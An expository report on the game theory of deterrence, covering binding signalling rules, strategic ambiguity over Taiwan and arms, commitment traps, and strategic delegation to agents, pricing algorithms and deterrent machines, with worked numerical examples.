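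The rule reduces how much resolute defenders lose by signalling. Without it, resolute defenders in the running game have to give up 20, because irresolute ones would copy any signal that required a smaller loss. If the rule prevents copying, the two types only need to act in visibly different ways, so a resolute defender can choose whichever act loses the least, as long as the challenger can recognise it. If a resolute defender loses 1 through that act and an irresolute one still loses 20 by yielding, the average loss is 18.1. This average approaches 18 as the loss from signalling approaches zero.

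The rule can even require the irresolute type to perform the costly act. The two types only have to act differently, so the defender spends less on average by assigning the costly act to whichever type is less likely. If more than half of defenders are resolute, the resolute should do nothing and the irresolute should perform the costly act, which then shows weakness. Sawada and colleagues call this a reversal of meaning.

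Reversal, where irresolute defenders pay instead of resolute ones, can't arise in the original running game, because the challenger stays out anyway if at least 25% of defenders are resolute. But suppose 70% are resolute and the challenger gains 120, not 10, if the defender yields. The challenger then stays out only if the chance of a fight is at least 80%, so it attacks unless it gets a signal that the defender is resolute. Without a binding rule, a sunk cost of 20 separates the resolute from the irresolute, and defenders lose 20 on average. A binding rule under which the resolute pay 1 cuts the average loss to 6.7, and if the irresolute pay instead, it falls to 6.3. Nearly all of the gain comes from having a binding rule.

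Large audience costs still do better than any such rule for the defender, though not always for peace. The table compares the options in the original running game, first when the defender can deter every challenger and then when 20% of challengers attack regardless:

| Signal | Average loss | Chance of a fight | Average loss with 20% undeterrable | Chance of a fight with 20% undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
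| None | 21 | 10% | 21 | 10% |
| Smallest separating sunk cost | 20 | 0% | 20.2 | 2% |
| Audience cost of 5 | 20.4 | 8% | 20.4 | 8% |
| Audience cost above 10 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 20% |
| Reducible cost of 11 | 11 | 0% | 14.8 | 20% |
| Binding rule, act costing 1 | 18.1 | 0% | 18.7 | 2% |

Audience costs can also work without forcing anyone to fight. If 80% of challengers attack regardless, an irresolute defender gains little by bluffing. It loses 20 if it keeps quiet. With an audience cost of 6, bluffing would lose it 26 four times out of five, or 20.8 on average, so it keeps quiet. Only resolute defenders make threats, so no one incurs the audience cost.

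Below the size needed for either effect, a larger audience cost can leave the defender worse off. Suppose half of defenders are resolute and 20% of challengers attack regardless. Every defender makes the same threat, because silence would look weak, and the other challengers still stay out. An irresolute defender that meets a determined attacker then loses 21 if the audience cost is 1 and 25 if it is 5, and the higher audience cost deters no additional challengers. Sawada and colleagues prove that in their model a binding rule is better for the defender than audience costs in this range, and leads to fewer wars.

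Their results assume that the challenger's possible gains vary, and that each further increase in the challenger's belief that the defender is resolute helps the defender more than the last. This holds for several common distributions of those gains if the gains are large enough relative to the cost of war. It doesn't hold in the running game, where the challenger has a single threshold of 25%, so a rule that deliberately mixed some irresolute defenders with the resolute ones would do better still.

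### Could a machine apply the rule?

Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to bind a defender to such a rule. One is a law that requires certain visible measures under certain conditions. The American DEFCON system, which sets the readiness of US forces, already links levels of threat to prepared measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviets would immediately notice any reduction in readiness, and that the alert was using up many spare parts. The alert was therefore both visible and costly. The other way is an automated system that assesses resolve, selects the act and carries it out, for instance by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. Reiter's finding that states do not let computers start wars does not count against this, because people would still decide whether to fight.

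Resolve is harder to measure than a threat. Radar can detect missiles, but resolve depends on how much the people in charge value what they might lose. A machine could only infer this from indirect evidence, such as trade with a disputed region or votes in parliament. It might judge resolve better for a company defending a market, because the company's accounts show what the market is worth. In either case, an irresolute defender would want to manipulate the machine's inputs, because being classed as resolute would save it 20.

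The system does not need to be perfect, however. Sawada and colleagues leave open what happens if a defender can sometimes override the rule, but we can work it out for the running game. Suppose some irresolute defenders perform the act meant for resolute ones, through a measurement error, false data or an override. If at most one in three irresolute defenders does this, at least 25% of those performing the act are resolute, so the challenger stays out. If more do, the challenger has reason to attack even those who perform it.

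The challenger must also be able to check the rule, as the model assumes it can. A challenger that sees only the act sees a defender spend 1, which any irresolute defender would also do to save 20. Quek's respondents, who knew of no rule, found a threat with a small sunk cost no more believable than one without. The problem is worse under a reversed rule, because a resolute defender does nothing and a challenger that doesn't know the rule has no reason to take that as a sign of strength.

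A published law is fairly easy to check, at least if courts and officials reliably enforce it. With software, the challenger would have to know that the program it was shown is the one in use and that the program's data are genuine, and the defender may want to keep those data secret. If the challenger took the rule on trust, the defender would do best to have no rule. It could perform the low-loss act whether or not it was resolute, and lose 1 instead of 18.1 on average. A challenger that realizes this will ignore the act unless it can verify the rule.

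## Deliberate ambiguity: leaving the other side unsure

In the running game, resolute defenders want the challenger to know that they would fight. Irresolute defenders lose 20 if the challenger recognises them, so they would rather keep it unsure. This protects them only if enough defenders are resolute. If 30% were resolute and nobody revealed anything, the challenger would stay out and no defender would lose anything, but with the original 10% it attacks.

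A party can leave others unsure in four ways. It can hide what it has, such as its weapons. It can be vague about exactly which acts would bring a response. It can leave its response to chance at odds that others know, as with a coin toss. Or it can leave even the odds unknown. Economists call this last kind Ellsberg ambiguity, after Daniel Ellsberg, who argued in 1961 that people prefer risks with known odds to risks with unknown ones.

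None of these is the same as indecision, in which a party has not yet made up its mind, or bluffing, in which it wants others to believe something false:

| What stays unclear | Deliberate ambiguity | Indecision | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender has | It refuses inspectors | It has not decided whether to arm | It parades dummy missiles |
| Which act is the trigger | It keeps its real limit secret | It has not settled on a limit | It announces a limit that it would not enforce |
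| The response, at known odds | It arranges a one-in-four chance of a fight | It has arranged nothing and will decide after the attack | It claims to have arranged such a chance but has not |
| The response, at unknown odds | It leaves the response to a process whose odds nobody knows | It wavers and cannot say what it will do | It has decided to yield but hints that it may fight |

A challenger can often predict that an irresolute defender will yield, even one that has not made up its mind, because the defender will lose less by yielding than by resisting when the attack comes.

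### Hiding what one has

Hidden weapons deter only an opponent that suspects they exist. During the Cuban missile crisis, the crews of the American ships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon, so the weapon did not deter them. Strong states may accept this loss of deterrence. Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state wants its opponent to know its strength while they bargain, but to underestimate it if they go to war.

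Doubt about their strength can protect weaker states. *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) shows how they can lose this protection. In its model, two countries are in an arms race, and each would attack if it knew it had more weapons. Both may hold back as long as neither knows how many the other has. If they can prove how many they have, a well-armed country will do so to deter attackers that are too weak to win. Silence then suggests weakness, which gives less well-armed countries a reason to disclose too.

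Suppose a defender and a challenger each have between 0 and 100 missiles, with every number equally likely, and whichever side has more missiles wins. As in the running game, the challenger gains 10 if its attack succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 75%. If defenders never reveal their stocks, only challengers with more than 75 missiles attack. If defenders can prove their numbers, one with 90 missiles does so, because then only challengers with more than 90 will attack it. Once every defender with more than 75 has disclosed, a silent one must have 75 or fewer, and any challenger with more than 56 attacks it. Defenders with between 56 and 75 then prefer to disclose, and the same reasoning repeats for defenders with fewer missiles. In the end the challenger knows every defender's stock and attacks whenever its own is larger, so the chance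 of an attack rises from 25% to 50%. Sobel concludes that the ability to disclose leaves both countries worse off on average, since either may turn out to be the weaker one.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) adds the possibility that a weak country arms itself. In the model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Big powers can be doves, which never attack, hawks, which always do, or opportunists, which attack if they know that the small power is unarmed. A few small powers are "crazy" because they might share their weapons with terrorists. A big power that thought it faced a crazy small power would be more inclined to attack if that small power was armed.

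That last assumption stops the unravelling that Sobel described. If small powers normally refuse inspection, one that showed its weapons might convince the big power that it was crazy. So small powers refuse inspection whether or not they are armed, and the big power has to guess which ones have weapons.

To see how this affects the incentive to arm, suppose that a small power loses 24 if it is attacked while unarmed, but only 4 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2.5 and works half the time. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed opponent is equally likely to be any value from −20 to +10, and its gain from attacking an armed one is 11 lower. If it leaves an opponent armed, it loses 21 if that opponent is crazy, as 10% are, and 1 otherwise.

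If inspectors reveal everything, a third of big powers attack an unarmed opponent but only one in fifteen attacks an armed one, so every small power starts a programme. If small powers refuse inspection, a quarter of big powers attack. A programme then saves a small power 20 if it works and the big power attacks, which is 2.5 on average and exactly what the programme costs. Normal small powers are therefore indifferent, and in equilibrium two-thirds of them start one. Ignoring the small cost of inspection, the results are:

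| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Small powers that start a programme | 100% | 70% |
| Small powers that end up armed | 50% | 35% |
| Chance of an attack | 20% | 25% |
| Chance that the small power is armed and the big power attacks | 3% | 9% |
| Average loss of a normal small power | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Refusing inspection thus partly replaces arming, but it also leads some opportunists to attack an armed opponent that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. In this example the small power is still slightly better off, but Baliga and Sjöström show that such mistakes can also leave it worse off. Hawks and doves prefer ambiguity because they face fewer weapons under it and the inspectors' findings wouldn't change their decisions. Some opportunists would rather know whether the small power is armed. If the big power can send a message first, there may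 be an equilibrium in which these opportunists demand inspections while hawks and doves both send conciliatory messages.

The case for ambiguity has limits even within the model. If weapons are so expensive that normal small powers would not seek them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. The model also always has an equilibrium with full disclosure, so it doesn't predict that states will be ambiguous. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein as an example of deliberate ambiguity. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States still invaded Iraq in 2003.

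A state may also face one enemy that would exploit its weakness and another that would feel threatened by its strength. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) finds that ambiguity can then be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Suppose the first attacks if it thinks the chance that the state is strong is below 25%, and the second attacks if it thinks that chance is above 50%. If both put it at 40%, neither attacks, but proof of either strength or weakness would lead one of them to attack. If their spies' reports are right 70% of the time, a report of weakness lowers the estimate to 22%, so the first enemy attacks, and a report of strength raises it to 61%, so the second attacks. With the same thresholds and starting estimate, ambiguity works only if the reports are right no more than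 60% of the time.

### Leaving the trigger vague

A challenger can go right up to a clearly marked line. Suppose the object in the running game comes in ten slices, each worth 1 to the challenger, and the defender announces that it will fight over the fifth. The challenger takes four slices and stops. If the challenger knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten slices, taking the first one carries a 10% risk of losing 30. That is an expected loss of 3 for a slice worth 1, so the challenger takes nothing.

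However, this works only if the challenger believes the defender might really fight over the first slice. Even a resolute defender values a slice at only 4 and would lose 30 by fighting, so a challenger that knows this will assume the line is further along. A threat to fight over a small loss needs commitment, and vagueness can't replace it. Vagueness also endangers a challenger that didn't want to cross the line and would have kept away from a marked one.

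### Leaving the response to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has a chapter on random promises and threats, and another on what Schelling calls the threat that leaves something to chance. An opponent may not believe a state that threatens to start a nuclear war deliberately, since that would be suicidal. The state can more plausibly threaten to do something that might lead to one, such as sending troops into a confrontation that neither side fully controls.

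A defender that is known to be irresolute can use such a threat in the running game. If it binds itself to fight with a probability of 25%, the challenger stays out, as it would if a fight were certain. If a challenger attacks anyway, a defender that is certain to fight loses 30, while one that has left it to chance loses 22.5 on average. If 20% of challengers attack regardless, leaving the fight to chance reduces the defender's average loss from 6 to 4.5 and the chance of a fight from 20% to 5%.

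The defender still needs a commitment, because after an attack it would rather yield and lose 20 than take its chances and lose 22.5 on average. The odds therefore have to be outside its control. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling notes that a state can sometimes get "a little credit for not having everything quite under control". But a party that really has lost control can't stop the risk from growing if it misjudged the odds.

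War Room (2026) applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan, which is much closer to China than to the United States and matters more to China's leaders. China may therefore doubt a threat of certain American intervention, but a risk of escalation may be enough to deter it. In Schram's (2025) *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional forces affect both the balance of power and how long a war lasts, and a longer war has more time to turn nuclear by accident. Schram finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces once this risk is taken into account, so relying on the risk of escalation would not necessarily let the United States manage with smaller ones.

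### Unknown odds and dual deterrence

American policy towards Taiwan has traditionally aimed to deter China from an unprovoked attack and to deter Taiwan from provoking a war by declaring independence. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) describes this as dual deterrence. Under strategic ambiguity, the United States reserves the right to defend Taiwan but doesn't commit to doing so. The theory, according to RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), is to keep all parties guessing.

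Leaving China and Taiwan to guess whether America would intervene may not restrain both. Suppose China stays out only if the chance of intervention is at least 60%, while Taiwan stays cautious only if it is 40% or less. No single probability meets both conditions. At 50%, China attacks and Taiwan is reckless. In Hummel's case, by contrast, any estimate between 25% and 50% kept both enemies away.

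Suppose China and Taiwan know only that the chance of the United States defending Taiwan is between 30% and 70%, and each assumes the worst for itself. China then plans for 70% and does not attack, while Taiwan plans for 30% and stays cautious. If both knew the exact chance, no figure in that range would restrain them both.

*Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) proves a result of this kind for a game devised by Joseph Greenberg. Two small countries each choose peace or war. If both choose peace, they and a superpower each get 4. If war breaks out, the superpower can't tell who started it but has to punish one of them. A country that starts a war gets 9 if the superpower punishes the other country and 0 if the superpower punishes it. A country therefore keeps the peace only if its chance of being punished is above 5/9 (about 56%). The two countries' chances add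 to 100%, so they can't both be that high. In the only Nash equilibrium, war is certain and the superpower gets an average of 0.5.

In Sass's version, the superpower can decide by drawing a ball from an urn whose contents nobody knows exactly. Suppose each country knows only that its chance of punishment is between 40% and 60%. If each assumes 60%, starting a war is worth 3.6 to it, so both keep the peace and the superpower gets 4. Sass sees a parallel in the talks between Egypt and Israel after their 1973 war. According to Henry Kissinger, who mediated for the United States, both feared American punishment if the talks failed. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that either country was reacting to unknown odds.

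The result depends on how the countries reason. If each treated the range as a single probability of 50%, it would value war at 4.5 and choose it. Likewise, a range of 30% to 70% would deter neither China nor Taiwan if both took the midpoint. Optimists would be even harder to deter, since China would plan for 30% and Taiwan for 70%. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2007), players can respond to ambiguity with optimism as well as pessimism. Whether governments, or language models acting for them, reason like pessimists is an empirical question.

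Howard Raiffa raised another objection in his 1961 reply to Ellsberg. Someone who has to bet on red or blue without knowing how many balls of each colour are in the urn can toss a coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can exploit a worker's dislike of unknown odds by leaving the pay rule ambiguous, but not if the worker can randomise in this way. Randomising is less useful against dual deterrence. It works for the urn because one bet wins whenever the other loses, whereas China's alternative to attacking is staying out, which has the same value whatever the United States would do. If attacking looks worse than staying out in the worst case, tossing a coin between them would only halve the risk, and staying out would still be better.

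Sass also assumes that the superpower can credibly commit itself to the urn and cannot look inside. An American president is not in that position. If China attacked, the president would decide what to do, and China can try to predict that decision from what the United States would gain or lose by intervening.

Whether a state can use ambiguity may also depend on the balance of power. In a model of US policy on Taiwan, *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* finds that an ambiguous strategy of Ellsberg's kind deters best. China behaves as if the United States would intervene, while Taiwan invests in its own defence as if the United States would not. But the United States can use this strategy only while it is much stronger than China. Once China is about as strong and can offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, the United States makes a clear commitment so that Taiwan does not change sides, even though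 this weakens deterrence.

### The case for clarity

Ambiguous commitments have a poor reputation among historians of war. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson gives the example of July 1914, when Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Many people have since blamed that vagueness for helping to cause the war.

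The worst combination is to sound unsure about whether you will fight and then fight. Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* compares it to telling a child that breaking curfew might go unpunished while secretly planning to ground her for life. In the game used throughout this report, a resolute defender that keeps quiet ends up in the same position, fighting a war that neither side wanted.

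Advocates of clarity over Taiwan also doubt that the United States still needs to restrain both sides. Just Security's *Strategic Ambiguity Isn't Working to Deter China on Taiwan* argues that the main danger is China's belief that it can invade with acceptable losses, not anything Taiwan might do. If that is right, only China's threshold of 60% matters, and a firm commitment meets it. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* adds that ambiguity made sense when China was weak and aligned with the United States against the Soviet Union, but that hiding American resolve makes miscalculation more likely now that China can use force.

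Clarity may even be compatible with dual deterrence, as The Strategist argues. Suppose the United States promised to defend Taiwan against an unprovoked attack, but not if Taiwan had declared independence. The chance of intervention would be near 100% in the first case and near zero in the second. That would satisfy both thresholds without relying on anyone's pessimism. But such a promise needs a trigger that everyone can recognise. Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* says that a shift to clarity would mean defining what happens in cases short of invasion, such as a blockade, and what response the United States is promising. It would also need forces and domestic support to back the promise.

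Clarity can also mean ruling out intervention. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* argues that Taiwan is not a vital American interest and that defending it has become too dangerous, so the United States should say openly that it will not fight. In the game's terms, this removes the risk of being drawn into a war but gives up the threat to intervene. Four of five papers on Taiwan that Brookings (2026) commissioned agreed on the need to make China's leaders doubt that taking the island by force was possible or wise, but differed on how much to reassure those leaders.

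Much of this disagreement is about facts that are hard to observe, especially how likely China thinks intervention is and whether a firm promise would make Taiwan less careful. Changing the policy can also affect those beliefs. When a new American strategy document used vaguer language about Taiwan in late 2025, an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that Beijing would read the change as weaker resolve.

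### Can a vague threat trap its maker?

Political scientist Scott Sagan raised a different worry in 2000. The United States had long left open whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, a policy known as calculated ambiguity. In 1991, for example, President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Leaders keep such threats vague to preserve their options, but Sagan argued that if an enemy ignored one, the president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation. He called this the commitment trap.

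A survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested whether the public would create such pressure. Participants read about a fictional president who announced that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. For one group, he made no threat. For a second, he threatened an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and for a third, he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Half of the stories ended with a nuclear response and half with a conventional one. Participants rated the president's handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale and said whether they would have preferred to use nuclear weapons.

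When the president responded conventionally, his approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat (p = 0.627), but significantly lower after the explicit threat. After the vague threat, people approved less of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear response. The 151 participants in a follow-up thought nuclear use about equally likely after either threat, so they evidently understood that the vague threat hinted at it.

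These results count against a trap created by American public opinion, but not against every version of Sagan's argument. Allies and enemies may judge a president differently, and a president who wrongly believes that voters will punish restraint could still feel trapped. The president in the experiment also always took some action, so the results don't show what would happen if he took none. If the public doesn't punish leaders for failing to carry out vague threats, those threats carry no audience cost and are less credible in the first place.

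### When ambiguity needs a commitment

A party may need to bind itself to stay ambiguous. Sawada and colleagues proposed a binding rule under which resolute and irresolute defenders perform different acts. In the running game, this rule reduced the average loss to about 18 if the acts cost almost nothing. A rule that deliberately blurs the difference does better. One such rule assigns the strong signal to every resolute defender and a random third of the irresolute ones. Out of 100 defenders, 10 resolute and 30 irresolute ones then send the signal, so a challenger who sees it faces a 25% chance of a fight and stays out. The challenger attacks only the other 60, who lose 20 each, and the average loss across all 100 falls to 12.

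If any more irresolute defenders sent the strong signal, the chance of a fight would fall below 25% and the challenger would attack everyone. But each of the 60 would save 20 by sending it, so without a binding rule they would all do so. The challenger would then learn nothing from the signal, and the average loss would return to 21. With an audience cost of 5, the same proportion of irresolute defenders bluffed, but only the risk of an attack stopped the others from bluffing too. Here the rule stops them, so the challenger doesn't have to attack.

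An adviser that always acts in the defender's interest can destroy ambiguity in a similar way. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker that can't tell which. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
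|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker learns nothing, it expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

The outcome changes if we add an AI system that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI says so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. But the attacker can then take silence as a sign of weakness, so it launches a major attack whenever the AI is silent. A weak defender gets −10, so the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI makes no mistakes, but it harms the defender because it can't refrain from helping when the defender is strong, much as Sobel's well-armed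 countries can't refrain from disclosing their weapons.

Telling only the defender doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, the defender can guess something it doesn't know or decline to guess. Without the AI, it declines, and the attacker's best response gives the defender a payoff of 3. If the AI privately tells the defender the answer, the defender guesses correctly, because that is better for it whatever the attacker does. But the attacker knows about the AI, expects the correct guess and changes its move, which reduces the defender's payoff to 2.

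These examples show that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. In both, the defender could avoid the loss if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent and the attacker knew about the commitment. An attacker that thought the AI was still free to speak would keep treating silence as a sign of weakness.

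## Delegation as a way to commit

An irresolute defender would yield if it had to decide after an attack. It can instead hand the decision, before any attack, to somebody or something that would fight. Economists call this strategic delegation, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. The threat fails because its maker would not want to carry it out.
2. An agent with other aims, or one that follows a fixed rule, would carry it out.
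3. The other side can see the agent's instructions.
4. The maker cannot take the decision back.

If all four conditions hold, delegation makes the threat credible. The first holds for 90 in 100 defenders in the running game. The other ten would fight anyway, so a visible agent would only save them from having to prove it. Delegation does not help if the threat fails for another reason, for example because the challenger doubts that the defender has weapons.

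### Finding an agent that would fight

Schelling saw two ways an agent can strengthen a bargainer. One is to give the agent instructions that are visibly hard to change, as when a messenger has carried an offer too far away for new orders to reach him in time. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* likewise treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a way for a player to commit to a strategy. The other way is to bring in an agent with interests of its own. When settling an accident claim, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

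Some people have proposed the same thing for nuclear weapons. Schelling mentions serious suggestions that German troops should have them, on the grounds that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them early in a war and that the Soviets knew this. He thought that proposals to let military commanders decide on nuclear use, an issue in the 1964 American presidential campaign, were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness.

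An owner who can't find an agent eager to compete can use pay to make one compete harder. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied firms whose owners write their managers' contracts. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit. The manager then produces more than a profit-maximiser would, which gives rivals a reason to produce less. If the firms compete on price, each owner pays the manager less for extra sales than those sales add to profit, so the manager competes less aggressively.

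Managers may not respond to such contracts as the theory expects. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) reports an experiment in which owners could pay managers according to profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, but they rarely did. The owners were right not to, because the two managers did not play as the theory predicts when their contracts differed.

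### A tough delegate in a bargain

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give an example in which a proposer can make a low offer, which leaves him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which leaves him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts either offer, since $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low one.

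Now suppose the responder hires a delegate under a tough contract, which pays the delegate only if she refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. If the proposer sees this contract, he makes the high offer, and the responder gains $4 minus the cost of hiring. The proposer has no use for a delegate, because he already gets $5 without one, the most he can get in this game.

Suppose instead that the proposer can see the delegate but not her contract, which might be a weak one that pays her for accepting any offer. If he puts the chance of the tough contract at *t*, a low offer is worth 5(1 − *t*) to him and a high offer is worth 1. He makes the high offer only if *t* is at least 80%.

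Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who cannot see the delegate's contract should still believe it is tough. A responder who wanted to accept a low offer could have done so in person and saved the fee, so paying for a delegate suggests that the delegate has orders to reject one. This assumes the proposer thinks nobody hires a delegate by mistake. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports the opposite effect in the laboratory. Responders who used a delegate with unseen instructions got a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer.

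### When the other side cannot see the contract

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's *Observable Contracts* (1990) showed that if everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome (one that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off) can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Delegation can therefore make promises credible as well as threats. For example, two firms that would otherwise undercut each other could reach a cooperative outcome through their managers' contracts.

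Much of this power disappears when contracts are secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that under certain conditions, contracts that outsiders can't observe don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes. The rival can respond only to what it thinks the contract contains, so the principal (the person who hires the agent) gains nothing by writing instructions that differ from what they would choose themselves against that response.

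This does not rule out the tough delegate. The high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome, but it rested on an empty threat to refuse a low offer. The contract gives the delegate a reason to carry out that threat. Katz's conditions are also demanding. Both sides must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort as the principal. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the principal.

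If outsiders can't check who is deciding, some people lie about it. In the experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third party divide a sum, or divide it themselves and claim that the third party had done it. A significant number of them lied. A defender is similarly tempted to claim falsely that a machine is in charge.

### Tearing up the contract

The tough contract has the same weakness as a bet with an outsider. After a low offer, the responder and the delegate would both gain by replacing the contract and sharing the dollar, so a proposer who foresees this makes the low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) explain in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* that, more generally, if principal and agent can renegotiate at any point without friction, delegation can produce only outcomes that backward induction would produce without delegation,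 even if the other side saw the original contract.

They also find that the commitment can survive if the principal does not know what the other side has done. With the dollar amounts above, suppose the delegate keeps whatever the proposer offers but owes the responder $5 if she accepts and 50 cents if she refuses. After a low offer, she would lose $4 by accepting and only 50 cents by refusing, so she refuses. After a high offer, she breaks even by accepting. If the offer is low, she would like to change the contract so that she owes only $1 for accepting. But she would gain even more from that change after a high offer, when it would earn her $4. A responder who can't see the offer and expects a high one therefore rejects the change, and the original contract stays in place.

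This protection fails in a similar-looking game that Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, because the agent there can propose a new contract that pays the principal more than the old one whatever the other side has done. It would usually fail for a defender under attack too, because the defender would know about the attack and agree at once to a new arrangement that saved it 10.

Other frictions can also help. In a model by Mathias Dewatripont that Gerratana and Koçkesen discuss, a firm signs a contract with its union before a competitor decides whether to enter the market. By the time the firm and union could renegotiate, the firm has private information about its situation, which can preserve enough of the contract to keep the competitor out. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that contracts also keep their strategic value if owners can renegotiate them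 only before they become common knowledge.

### Shops that price by rule

Online retailers already delegate pricing decisions to rules that their rivals can observe. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used high-frequency data to show that some retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals' prices. A firm typically reprograms its software less often than the software sets prices, so it is committed to the rule between updates. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, such rules can be fixed or can change through machine learning or human intervention.

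Prices can rise just because one seller can change its price faster than its rival. Suppose two shops have no costs and each sells 4 units when their prices are equal. Each dollar of price difference moves one unit of sales to the cheaper shop. If both set prices simultaneously, each charges $4 and earns $16. Now suppose one shop uses software that always finds the most profitable reply to the other's price. The slower shop does best to charge $6, and the software responds by charging $5. The slower shop sells 3 units and earns $18, while the faster one sells 5 and earns $25. Customers now pay $43 in total for eight units, up from $32.

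*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes the faster firm's ability to undercut as a threat that weakens the slower firm's incentive to compete. In the example, if the slower shop cut its price to $4, the software would lower its price too, and the shop would earn only $16. But the software's owner would want to respond this way anyway, so the threat was already credible.

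The value of commitment is clearer when the owner would sometimes like to break the rule. Suppose customers will pay at most $10, and the faster shop's software always charges a dollar less than its rival. The slower shop now sells 3 units at any price up to $10, so it charges $10. The faster shop charges $9 and earns $45. While the slower shop is charging $10, the faster shop could earn $49 by dropping to $7. But if the slower shop expected this, it would return to $6, and the faster shop would earn only $25. So the faster shop is better off if it can't reprogram its software quickly.

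Brown and MacKay's data link price differences between retailers to differences in their technology, but the claim that algorithms can raise prices overall comes from their model. They also show that firms that all use fast algorithms can sustain collusive prices without the usual strategies of collusion. However, pricing is a favourable case for commitment by rule, because a retailer sees its rival's software respond repeatedly and can work out the rule without reading it. A challenger facing a deterrent machine has no such record to learn from, because the machine never acts if deterrence succeeds.

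### A machine the challenger only half believes in

In the running game, the challenger may doubt both that it has seen the machine's real instructions and that the defender would leave the machine in charge. Let *x* be the challenger's estimate of the probability that a machine is switched on, will fight if attacked, and will not be overridden. Otherwise, the decision falls to a human, who is resolute 10% of the time. The challenger then expects a fight with probability *x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.9*x*, which reaches the required 25% when *x* is 1/6.

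Even a machine that the challenger seriously doubts can therefore deter it. If the challenger sees an even chance that the machine is on, it stays out even if it also expects a human to override the machine two times in three. The required belief rises with what the challenger stands to gain:

| Challenger's gain if the defender yields | Chance of a fight needed | Belief in the machine needed |
|---|---|---|
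| 10 | 25% | 17% |
| 30 | 50% | 44% |
| 120 | 80% | 78% |
| 270 | 90% | 89% |

The calculation keeps the challenger's loss from a fight fixed at 30. If that loss grew in proportion to the gain, the required belief would remain at one in six, because it depends only on the ratio between the two. The calculation also assumes that the machine never strikes unless attacked. Mistaken strikes would weaken the threat's implied assurance that a challenger who doesn't attack won't be struck.

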